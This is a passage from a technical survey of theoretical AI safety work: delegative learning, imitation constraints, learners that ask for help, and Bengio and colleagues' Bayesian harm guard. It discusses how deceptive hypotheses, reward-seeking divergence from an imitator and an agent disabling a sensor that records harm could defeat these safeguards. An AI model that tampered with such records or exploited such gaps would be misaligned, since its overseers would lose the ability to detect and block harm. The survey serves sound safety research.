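The dependence on N is much worse than in prediction. With 1,000 hypotheses, the horizon has to exceed 10^18 rounds before the limit on regret falls below 1, even if all the other factors equal 1. A mixture predicting a deterministic process with the same number of equally weighted hypotheses makes at most 9 errors. Kosoy's algorithm also needs to know the horizon in advance. MIRI's *New paper* (2019), which announced this work, acknowledges that the models make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions, though Kosoy thinks they already capture some of the most essential features of the problem.

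### Catastrophes that the demonstrator cannot prevent

The first sanity condition is very strong if a catastrophe is already looming, because each round of delay carries some risk of permanent loss, so a sane demonstrator would have to respond perfectly. But an agent is most useful when the human cannot deal with the danger alone.

Kosoy therefore extended the theory to environments with safe, dangerous and corrupt states. The demonstrator must be sane in safe states. In dangerous ones, the demonstrator may lose long-term value at a small rate δ per round, which is roughly the rate at which catastrophes occur. If the best policy takes an average of τ rounds to reach safety, the agent's expected total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls short of that policy's by at most about

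δ × τ^(1/4) × (1 - γ)^(-3/4)

This simplified form applies when catastrophes typically happen well within the horizon and the best policy needs only a small part of it to reach safety.

In Kosoy's example, reaching safety requires submitting a secret code of n binary digits. The demonstrator types and deletes digits at random, but can recognize the right code when it appears on the screen and almost never submits a wrong one. Each step carries a catastrophe risk of order 1/n^5. The demonstrator alone needs around 2^n steps to find the code, so a catastrophe is almost certain when n is large. The agent has a short list of candidate codes, so it can type one quickly and then let the demonstrator decide whether to submit it.

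The agent's probability of catastrophe is at most of order n^(-1/4), which tends to zero very slowly. Ignoring constants, this bound is still 10% for a code of 10,000 digits. The example nevertheless shows that an agent can avoid a catastrophe its demonstrator could not, provided the demonstrator can recognize a good plan.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

All these results rely on realizability, which is harder to defend for agents than for predictors because the environment contains other agents and may contain the agent itself. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that even AIXI's hypothesis class is too small, because an environment that contains another AIXI isn't computable.

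Kosoy's later work, known as infra-Bayesianism, allows a hypothesis to be true without being complete. A hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for the results of an action, rather than just one, and the agent values the action by the worst distribution in the set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe the movement of the robot's arm fairly well, while a hypothesis about the people in the house might specify only the limits of their behaviour. That hypothesis remains true however the people react to the robot's earlier actions, as long as they stay within those limits.

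Regret is now the shortfall from the best reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. Several hypotheses can be true at once. If one guarantees an average reward of 0.4 and a more detailed one guarantees 0.6, an agent with low regret against both must eventually average about 0.6 or more. Kosoy (2025, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*) develops this idea for repeated choices between options and describes the setting as a game against an opponent who picks the distribution.

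For tasks that consist of T separate episodes, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret of order

H × √(S³ × A × T)

up to logarithmic factors. H is the length of an episode and S is the number of states. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With H = S = 10, A = 5 and a million episodes, the new bound allows an average loss of about 0.7 per episode and the old one about 3.7, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the algorithm isn't computationally efficient. The episodes also start afresh, so entering a trap spoils only one of them, and the result does not replace a demonstrator where a trap would be permanent.

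Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind for *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). In their main test, the agent chooses repeatedly between two options that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In a risky world, the second option also has a small chance of a catastrophe that reduces the reward by 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worse case without assigning a probability to being in a risky world.

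| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution helped only when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong. In safe worlds, the two options differ by 0.4 per round, so a regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent typically chose the worse one 99 times. Both agents had safe and risky worlds among their hypotheses, so this experiment tests the effect of a bad prior, not of a missing true hypothesis. The implementation handles only problems whose state doesn't change, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

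### Keeping an agent close to an imitator

The third response limits how far an agent diverges from a predictor of human behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues describe a failure of this approach when the predictor is a Bayesian mixture. Like the dogmatic prior's failure, it arises from claims about situations that the data have not yet tested.

Part of the problem is that the bound on total error keeps the demonstrator's divergence from the imitator small, but not the reverse. The imitator must give reasonable probability to whatever the demonstrator does, but it may also give some probability to things the demonstrator never does. If the demonstrator never deletes a certain file and the imitator gives deletion a probability of 1%, the demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence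 from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

An agent that seeks rewards can exploit this leftover probability. The theorem concerns the moment when some event E happens for the first time. Choose any level of expected reward below the maximum. Cohen and colleagues prove that some policy exceeds that level while its total divergence from the imitator is at most about

K(U) + K(E) + K(z) + d

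bits. K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, and U is the agent's reward function. The number z is the chosen level multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant for the code that searches for a good policy.

The proof uses the variants described earlier, which copy an ordinary hypothesis until E and then predict reward-seeking actions. The expression above is the extra length of such a variant. If this extra length is 25 bits (about 17 nats), a budget of 20 nats does not prevent the agent from switching to nearly optimal reward-seeking.

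More training data barely helps. It affects the limit only indirectly, as simple events gradually occur and stop being new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse, because it measures how much probability the agent moves, regardless of how unlikely the new actions were under the imitator. The agent would gain most by moving that probability to the actions that earn the most reward, so only reward-optimal actions would become more likely, even if the imitator were perfect. A limit on Kullback-Leibler divergence at least rules out any action to which the imitator gives zero probability.

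The experiment with Mixtral, in which an agent playing a teacher learned to stay silent, also measured how much the conversations deteriorated. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and chose the original model's over the agent's in 89% of cases when the agent had a budget of 20 nats, and in 85% when it had 10. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agent gave empty replies more often, although its average divergence per token was lower. After the agent had switched to silence, staying silent added almost no divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence rather than the average per token.

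The proposed remedy uses the cautious imitator's minimum probabilities instead. These can sum to much less than 1, in which case there might be no complete policy that fits within the budget. So the agent must be able to decline to act, ideally by making a query. Scoring every unfinished history as zero would encourage the agent to act whenever the budget permits.

### What the human has to provide

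| Approach | What the demonstrator must do | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | Never cause the catastrophe, even in situations the agent has created | Their probability tends to zero, at an unknown rate |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Never lose long-term value in any state, and sometimes act optimally | Grow as the fourth root of the horizon |
| Agent close to an ordinary imitator | Provide examples of acceptable behaviour | None, but the protection can fail |
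| Agent close to the cautious imitator | Never take the forbidden action | Needed whenever the limit leaves no acceptable action |

Kosoy's agent requires the most judgement from the demonstrator, who has to recognize every trap, including those that only an expert in the agent's plans would notice. Kosoy has suggested defining safety by what the demonstrator believes instead of by the true environment. The agent would then do as well as possible according to the demonstrator's beliefs, but it would inherit any false belief about which actions are safe.

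The pessimistic agent needs less skill from its demonstrator. A mediocre demonstrator lowers the performance that the theorem guarantees but does not weaken the guarantee about precedents. But the agent can need help whenever something new is about to happen, and there is no known limit on how long someone must remain available.

Keeping an agent close to the cautious imitator requires that the demonstrator never take the forbidden action, but it doesn't require any judgement about rewards or long-term value. All three approaches also need a prior that gives weight to the truth. Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid this requirement in their work on asking for help.

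## Plaut, Zhu and Russell: avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell replace the prior with two assumptions. The demonstrator's policy must belong to a known class that is not too complex, and an action that is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. Under these assumptions, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the demonstrator's as the planned number of rounds grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help tends to zero.

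### The product objective

In each round, the learner observes an input, such as a patient's test results, and then either acts or makes a query. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that no catastrophe has happened before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is therefore the product of the T payoffs. Regret is the demonstrator's product minus the learner's on the same inputs.

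A learner with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has an average loss of 0.001, which is good performance by the standards of most online learning theory. But its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds is only 37%, so its regret is 0.63 if the demonstrator is always safe.

The aim is for this total regret to tend to zero as T grows. The learner knows T in advance and uses stricter settings from the start when T is larger, but the risk already taken doesn't shrink during a run.

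The learner never observes the payoffs, because in practice people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from queries, which reveal the demonstrator's action for the current input. The learner then takes that action, so a round with a query is exactly as safe as the demonstrator. Low regret therefore gives little assurance of safety if the demonstrator is dangerous.

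The learner relies on an assumption called local generalization to draw conclusions about inputs it has not asked about. Suppose the learner faces input x but takes the action the demonstrator would take for another input x'. Its payoff then differs from the payoff of the demonstrator's action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x', where L is a constant.

### Why the problem is impossible in general

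Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the fraction of rounds in which a learner queries the demonstrator tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1. In that worst case, the learner is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, although the demonstrator never would. This holds even if the inputs are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, and the learner knows L and all the inputs in advance.

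The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into f equal sections, and a coin flip decides which of two actions is right in each section. The right action has a payoff of 1 throughout the section, while the wrong action's payoff falls steadily from 1 at the edges to 1 - L/(2f) in the middle. Both actions are perfectly safe at the edges, so the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query in one section gives no information about any other, so the learner can only guess in sections where it has not queried.

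Suppose L is 1 and there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries. At least 9,000 sections contain no query, and the learner guesses wrong in about half of them. The learner therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, with an average risk of 0.000025 each. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^-11.25, or 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections has to lie between the number of queries and the number of rounds. With a million sections, a wrong action would have at most a 1 in 2 million chance of causing catastrophe, so even a learner that was wrong in every round would have a 61% chance of avoiding it. With 1,000 sections, the learner could ask once in each. If queries grow more slowly than rounds, there is always a suitable number in between once the run is long enough.

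### VC and Littlestone dimension

The construction works because any pattern of right answers across the sections is possible. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which every pattern of yes-or-no answers matches some policy in the class. In the construction, it equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

The Littlestone dimension is at least as large as the VC dimension, because it allows each question to depend on the earlier answers. It can be much larger. For example, a threshold policy answers "yes" for every input above some cutoff. The class of all threshold policies with cutoffs between 0 and 1 has a VC dimension of 1, because none of them answers "yes" for the lower of two inputs and "no" for the higher. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always choose an input in the middle of the range where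 the cutoff may still lie, which leaves either answer possible.

The positive result requires one of two conditions:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, in which case an adversary may choose the inputs.
- The class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are σ-smooth. This means that the adversary chooses only a distribution for each input, and the distribution gives no set of inputs more than 1/σ times its uniform probability.

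With σ = 0.01, the adversary can confine the inputs to 1% of the range but can't choose exact points. Ordinary online learning, where errors are never catastrophic, is possible under the same two conditions.

### The algorithm

The designers first replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and give every policy on the list the same weight. They also set a query probability p and a distance limit r. In each round, the learner does the following:

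1. With probability p, it asks the demonstrator, follows the answer and reduces the weight of every policy that disagreed.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and finds the action that this policy proposes.
3. Among its stored inputs, it looks for the nearest one for which the demonstrator took the proposed action. If there is none within distance r, it asks the demonstrator, follows the answer and stores the input with it.
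4. If there is one within distance r, it takes the proposed action.

A version of Hedge that learns only from queries sets the weights and keeps the number of wrong proposals small. The distance check ensures that any wrong action the learner takes has a payoff no more than L × r below the demonstrator's. The total regret is at most the number of errors times L × r, because the chance of at least one additional catastrophe cannot exceed the sum of the additional risks.

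Suppose the inputs are single numbers and there are a million rounds. The recommended settings are p = 0.1 and r = 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes about 100 errors, each of which adds at most 0.0001 × L to the risk, for a total of 0.01 × L.

If inputs have n coordinates, the regret is at most of order

(d × L / σ) × T^(-1/(2n + 1)) × log T

where d is the VC or Littlestone dimension. The factor 1/σ applies only to the VC case. The expected number of queries is at most of order

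T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)) × ((d / σ) × log T + D^n)

where D is the greatest distance between two inputs. These bounds are for two possible actions. With more actions, the learner runs one copy of the algorithm for each, and both bounds grow in proportion to the number of actions.

Without local generalization, the result fails even for a class as simple as intervals, which has VC dimension 2. Suppose the demonstrator answers "yes" only inside one short interval and any wrong answer is fatal. A learner that rarely asks will probably never ask about an input inside the interval, but over a long run some input will almost certainly fall there.

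### A one-dimensional example

Plaut, Zhu and Russell also give a simpler algorithm for inputs that are single numbers. It handles thresholds even when an adversary chooses every input, although thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension. The learner divides the range into intervals and asks for help once in each interval it uses. After an interval has been in use for a set number of rounds, the learner splits it in half and asks again in any half that doesn't contain an earlier query.

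Suppose a learner uses a risk score between 0 and 1 to decide whether to treat each patient. The demonstrator treats everyone with a score of at least 0.62. There are 100 rounds, the first intervals are 0.1 wide, and each interval splits after 10 uses.

| Score | Interval | Learner's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.5 to 0.6 | Asks, and learns not to treat |
| 0.53 | 0.5 to 0.6 | Does not treat, which is right |
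| 0.64 | 0.6 to 0.7 | Asks, and learns to treat |
| 0.61 | 0.6 to 0.7 | Treats, which is wrong |

If more patients with a score of 0.61 arrive, the learner keeps treating them until the interval splits. Both 0.61 and 0.64 are then in the interval from 0.6 to 0.65, so the errors continue for another 10 rounds. The next split separates the two scores, and the learner asks about 0.61 and stops treating these patients.

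Only an interval that contains the cutoff can produce errors, and each split halves the greatest possible cost of an error. If the first intervals have width 1/g and split after T/g uses, the total additional risk is at most

L × (T/g) × (1/g + 1/(2g) + 1/(4g) + …) = 2LT/g²

The agent makes at most 5g queries. With L = 1 and g = T^(3/4), it queries in at most 16% of a million rounds, and the additional risk is at most 0.2%. Over a billion rounds, these limits fall to 2.8% and 0.006%.

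An adversary could still make the learner err often by choosing inputs close to the cutoff. But these errors do the least harm, because the demonstrator takes the action the learner chose on inputs a tiny distance away.

### Irreversible dynamics

The results so far compare the learner with the demonstrator on the same inputs. If the learner's action leads to a ruined situation, it is compared with a demonstrator in the same ruined situation. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) instead start both from the same state and let each follow its own path. The learner must also earn rewards, not just stay safe. Regret is now the demonstrator's expected total reward minus the learner's, so a learner that falls into a trap adds to its regret in every later round.

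Their proof has three steps, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one:

1. Take any learner that sees the right answer in every round, and let R(k) be the limit on its regret over k rounds. If it sees the answer only in a random sample of about k out of T rounds, its regret is at most (T/k) × R(k).
2. Adding the distance check turns this learner into one that avoids catastrophe, with a total additional risk of at most some small number q.
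3. Any learner with this guarantee for all payoff functions earns at most (T + 1) × q less than the demonstrator, with rewards between 0 and 1 per round.

The third step requires no change to the algorithm. The learner can lose reward by acting worse than the demonstrator would in the states it reaches, and this loss is at most q in total. It can also lose reward by reaching worse states than the demonstrator would have reached. To bound this second loss, Plaut and colleagues define payoffs in terms of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. They can choose these payoffs after the run because the learner never sees payoffs, so the choice doesn't affect its behavior. The second loss is then at most q per round, or T × q in total.

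This step needs a version of local generalization for the dynamics. When the learner copies the demonstrator's action from a similar state, the probabilities of the next states must change by at most L times the distance between the two states.

The final regret is at most of order

L × T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)) × (d × log T + 1/σ)

and the number of queries grows with the same power of T. The average loss of reward per round and the share of rounds with a query therefore both tend to zero. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, the term 1/σ disappears. Otherwise, the states must be σ-smooth, which is a strong condition in a nearly deterministic world, where each action leads to one particular state.

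The new algorithm also needs fewer queries than the 2024 one, but for both, the share of rounds with a query falls very slowly when inputs have many coordinates. The table shows how many rounds it would take for that share to fall to 10% if it depended only on the power of T.

| Coordinates per input | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^6 | 10^4 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 10^6 |
| 10 | 10^42 | 10^22 |
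| 100 | 10^402 | 10^202 |

This is because the learner has to ask at least once in each region of the input space that it visits, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, n. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n, and suggest that an initial set of demonstrations could improve them considerably.

They also acknowledge that their learner needs to measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The learner doesn't need to know how the distance measure works. In their example, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable measure would have to place the two far apart.

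Unlike Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, this approach allows infinitely many states and needs no posterior over environments. But it guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the demonstrator, whereas Kosoy's agent can do better.

### Imitating a noisy expert

The demonstrator in both papers always takes the same action for the same input. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies an expert whose answers are partly random. In selective sampling, an adversary presents an input, and the learner predicts a label and then decides whether to ask the expert for one. The learner has a class of models, one of which gives the true probabilities of the expert's answers. The margin of an input is the gap between the probabilities of the expert's two most likely answers.

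Their algorithm, SAGE, tracks all models that have stayed close to its predictions on the inputs where it queried the expert. It queries the expert on a new input if one of these models differs from the current prediction by enough to change the most likely answer. With high probability, every prediction it makes without a query matches the expert's most likely answer. Its avoidable errors therefore all occur in rounds with a query, where it must predict before it receives the expert's reply.

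The number of queries required depends on the eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, some model in the class stays close to the true model on all earlier inputs but clearly differs from it on that one. Deceptive hypotheses that deviate from the true model one after another would produce such a sequence.

If the margin is always more than ε and the class has N models, the regret is at most of order log N / ε, and the number of queries is at most of order

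E × log N / ε²

where E is the eluder dimension. With a million models and a margin of 0.5, the regret is about 28, ignoring constants. The number of queries is about 550 if E is 10, but 55 million if E takes its largest possible value, N - 1.

Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Sekhari and colleagues construct a class of √T models for which any algorithm that makes fewer than √T queries has regret of at least √T in some case, even with a clear margin. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, a smaller quantity can replace the eluder dimension.

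They extend the method to tasks with many steps, such as driving. If the expert is noisy, a learner that only studies recorded demonstrations may need a number that grows as 2^H, where H is the number of steps, which is about a trillion for 40 steps. A learner that can ask the expert about the situations it reaches avoids this exponential growth. The expert needs a clear preference only in situations that its ideal policy would lead to, so a human driver may be unsure what to do in emergencies that good driving would avoid. But each task restarts after H steps and the reward per step is bounded, so these results don't rule out a permanent catastrophe.

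The three dimensions can differ enormously for the same class:

| Class of policies | VC | Littlestone | Eluder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million policies, each answering "yes" for a different item | 1 | 1 | 999,999 |
| Thresholds between 0 and 1 | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Intervals between 0 and 1 | 2 | Infinite | Infinite |

Plaut, Zhu and Russell can handle thresholds and intervals because they allow some errors and use the distance check to make each one cheap.

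### Complexity in place of prior weight

The debate about query counts for Bayesian mixtures was largely about the weight ratio. In this approach, simplicity gives a deceptive policy no advantage, because every policy on the list starts with the same weight and the dimension of a class does not depend on the length of any program. The approach still assumes realizability, since the demonstrator's policy must be in the class.

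The distance check also limits what a deceptive policy can do once the learner picks it. The learner takes a proposed action without asking only if the demonstrator took the same action for a similar input. Suppose a policy behaves well until a certain date and then proposes something disastrous. If the date is part of the input, a much later date makes the input unfamiliar, so the learner asks. If the date is not part of the input, the learner may act without asking, and the guarantee depends on the action still being safe. Avoiding disaster then depends mainly on whether the distance measure reflects everything that matters for safety, rather than on which program is shorter.

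But deceptive policies can make the class more complex. Suppose the designers start with thresholds and add every policy that departs from a threshold on up to k small ranges of inputs. The VC dimension is then at least k, because the ranges can produce any pattern of answers on k separate inputs. If the number of ranges is unlimited, the dimension is infinite and the impossibility result applies. A Bayesian mixture would give policies with many ranges very little weight, since each range adds bits to the policy's description.

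The list of policies can also be far too long to use. For a class with VC dimension 10 and a million rounds, the standard bound on the list's length is about 10^76 policies. The learner has to store and update a weight for each one, unless the designers find a way to avoid listing them.

Large neural networks make both problems much worse. A network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension, but for standard designs this dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. With a VC dimension of a billion, the 2025 bound on additional risk falls below 1 only after more than 10^36 rounds, even if each input is a single number and L is 1. Sekhari and colleagues point out that complex model classes typically have an infinite VC dimension, and they rely on the expert's margin instead. This can keep the regret small, but the number of queries still depends on the eluder dimension, so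 a rich enough class could require a query in almost every round.

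## Bengio and colleagues: refusing actions that a plausible hypothesis calls harmful

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen, Malkin and colleagues use a Bayesian mixture only as a guard, whereas the learners in the previous sections choose actions themselves. Another AI system, the agent, proposes an action. The guard estimates the probability that the action would cause harm and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold C.

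Hypotheses that fit the data equally well may disagree about harm. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is at least as high as the correct probability. With a large enough class of hypotheses, a guard that used the highest prediction would block every action, so their guard considers only plausible hypotheses.

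Harm can be any yes-or-no event to which each hypothesis assigns a probability. The developers don't have to write down an exact rule for what counts as harm, but they need data that carries information about it. The paper leaves finding such data to future work.

### Independent data

The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the class is countable with no duplicates, and that the true hypothesis has positive prior weight. Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem then implies that the posterior weight of the true hypothesis tends to 1 with probability 1, so it is the heaviest hypothesis from some round on.

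The guard multiplies each hypothesis's posterior weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and picks the hypothesis with the highest product. Once the true hypothesis has the highest weight, the picked hypothesis predicts at least as high a probability of harm as the true one, because its product is at least as high and its weight is no higher.

The theorem doesn't specify when this begins. If a rival starts with 2^20 times the weight of the true hypothesis and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two is 0.01 per observation, the true hypothesis needs about 1,400 observations to catch up. It needs far more if the two differ only on very rare observations.

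### Data that the agent influences

An agent's actions affect what the guard observes, so the observations are not independent. For this case, the guard uses the same top set as the cautious imitator, with the same parameter α. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm that any hypothesis in the set predicts.

Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If α is less than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 - δ, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any action in any round. By the martingale argument, the true hypothesis stays in the top set with at least this probability. The estimate is the maximum prediction in that set, so it can't be lower than the true hypothesis's prediction. If w is 2^-20 and δ is 1%, this condition requires α to be below about 10^-8.

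Because the bound covers all actions at once, an agent gains nothing by searching for proposals that would fool an exact guard. But C limits the risk of each action separately, and 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk together have a 93% chance of causing harm.

A weaker bound does not use the top set. It divides the highest product of posterior weight and harm by δ × w. In the same example, this multiplies the product by about 10^8, so the bound is usually far above 1 and therefore useless.

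### An estimate with three hypotheses

Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant proposes to raise the pressure in a tank, and C is 10%.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Mistaken | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.0130 |
| True | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.0080 |

The mixture's average is the sum of the last column, about 2.2%, so a guard that used it would allow the action. The rule for independent data picks the mistaken hypothesis and also allows the action, at 5%. This rule fails because the true hypothesis does not yet have the largest weight.

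With α = 0.01, all three hypotheses are in the top set, so the estimate is 20% and the guard blocks the action. With α = 0.1, the true hypothesis drops out, so the estimate falls to 5% and the guard allows the action.

The deceptive hypothesis holds most of the weight, but understating harm does not lower the maximum as long as the true hypothesis is in the top set.

### Tampering with the record of harm

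The data may show only whether someone recorded harm, not whether harm occurred. One hypothesis treats the record as a report of real harm, as the developers intend, while another predicts only what the record will show. As long as the record is accurate, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so correct labels can't change the ratio of their weights. If the agent disables a sensor, the data will favour the second hypothesis.

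A low enough α keeps both hypotheses in the top set until the record first fails. If the intended hypothesis counts tampering as harm, the guard can therefore block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the intended hypothesis may lose so much weight that the guard no longer blocks tampering.

### Excessive blocking

A hypothesis that overstates harm affects the guard's decisions much more than one that understates it. Suppose a hypothesis with 2% of the weight gives a safe action a 90% probability of harm, while all the others give it 1%. The weighted average is 2.8%, but a guard with α = 0.01 uses the 90% figure and blocks the action. A deceptive hypothesis could steer the agent to a particular option by making the guard block all the others. The true hypothesis still limits the risk of that option to C, but the agent may be unable to do its job.

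More data may not help, because no observation can refute a hypothesis that predicts disaster only from an action the guard always blocks, as with the dogmatic prior. Suppose the true hypothesis has 20 bits, δ is 1/128 and α is 2^-28. Even after the true hypothesis has gained half the total weight, any variant of it that is up to 27 bits longer stays in the top set. The top set can therefore contain many hypotheses that give false warnings about untried actions.

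Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest using a demonstrator to show that some actions are harmless, as the pessimistic agent does. Such demonstrations would not refute false warnings about new actions, and taking new actions may be the reason for using a capable agent.

### The exploding bandit

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* tests the guards on a game with ten options, called arms. Each arm has ten random yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features are valuable, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses. An arm's average reward is the number of valuable features it has, and rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1.

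If a reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, about 4.1. An arm with exactly this average would make the bandit explode half the time. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 rounds and ends early if the guard blocks every arm. The experiment ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

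| Guard | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows the true hypothesis | Almost no explosions if C is low, many if C is 10% |
| Uses the mixture's average | No explosions if C is low, frequent ones if C is higher, and generally less reward than the guard that knows the truth |
| Top set with α near 1 | Rarely blocks, so explosions are frequent |
| Top set with α near 0 | Blocks almost everything, so there are few explosions and little reward |
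| Rule for independent data | About as cautious as the top set with a low α, although the data are not independent |

With intermediate values of α, the top-set guard performs much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Taking more risk at first earns more reward, but when C is 10% and α is high, early explosions begin to reduce the reward.

The theorem provides a guarantee here only if α is below 1/1,024, and at that level all the hypotheses are in the top set at the start. For any given arm, one of these hypotheses counts all of the arm's features as valuable. With C at 10%, the guard therefore blocks any arm that has three or more of the ten features. In about 57% of episodes, this rules out all ten arms before the first move. A guard that used the average would do so in fewer than 1% of episodes.

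In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random and no guard intervened. For larger α, the top-set estimate was at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem requires. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually produced an underestimate. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, where caution matters less. None of the hypotheses was deceptive, so the experiment measures the drawbacks of caution but not how well it protects against deception.

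### The Scientist AI

The guard is part of a larger plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), where Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world but has no goals. Its world model generates causal hypotheses, and its inference machine answers questions by averaging over them. As a guard, the system would block an action that was too likely to violate the safety rules under even one plausible interpretation of them. The guard would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

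The plan is to train neural networks to approximate the posterior. One candidate is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a given reward. If the reward is a hypothesis's prior weight times the probability it assigns to the data, the network learns to sample hypotheses from the posterior. By early 2025, researchers had tried such methods only in narrow domains, with hypotheses short enough for much smaller networks than leading AI systems use.

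Sampling works better for estimating an average than for finding a maximum. If the true hypothesis has a posterior weight of 10^-8, it appears about once in 100 million samples. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the top set is much harder to approximate than the posterior, and suggest using search methods from optimization to find cautious hypotheses.

### From the maximum to the average

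*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) further develops the theory of the Scientist AI. A network called the Predictor estimates the posterior probability that a statement is true. It can answer directly or use an Explainer, a model that proposes unobserved facts that may bear on the question. In the second case, the Predictor judges those facts and averages over several sets of them. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

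The guard withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log odds of harm by at least a set threshold. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build the system. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a question about whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives a probability of 55%, but the guard estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so it withholds the answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log odds by about 3.7.

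This guard uses the Predictor's estimate of the average risk across hypotheses, not the maximum over a top set. A false warning counts only in proportion to its weight, which reduces excessive blocking. But a correct warning from a minority is discounted in the same way. In the chemical plant example, the average was 2.2% when the true risk was 20%.

The new safety theorem also measures danger by the posterior rather than by the true hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues argue that if an explanation involving a malicious agent dominated the posterior, querying the Predictor would reveal it, and the guard would become more cautious because the explanation would predict harm. This argument works for a hypothesis that describes a malicious agent and predicts its actions correctly. But a deceptive hypothesis would give harm a low probability at the decisive moment, and if it dominated the posterior,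 even a perfect Predictor would repeat the error. Bengio and colleagues rely on a neutral prior in which few hypotheses support a complicated harmful plan, so the weight ratio matters here too.

### The chance of training a dangerous Predictor

The theorem concerns a different danger, namely that training produces a Predictor that departs from the posterior in a harmful way. Call a Predictor dangerous if using it with the guard would raise the log odds of harm, as judged by the exact posterior, by more than a set amount. The probability that training produces one is at most

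F × R

Among networks with random initial weights, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss. F is the largest factor by which training raises this share at a given loss. The proof sums the risk over all levels of loss. If R were 10^-9 and F were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The difficulty is showing that R and F are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors, and that training doesn't favour such errors because it never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. In their example, harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors made each error independently, the fraction making all of them would be 10^-20,000.

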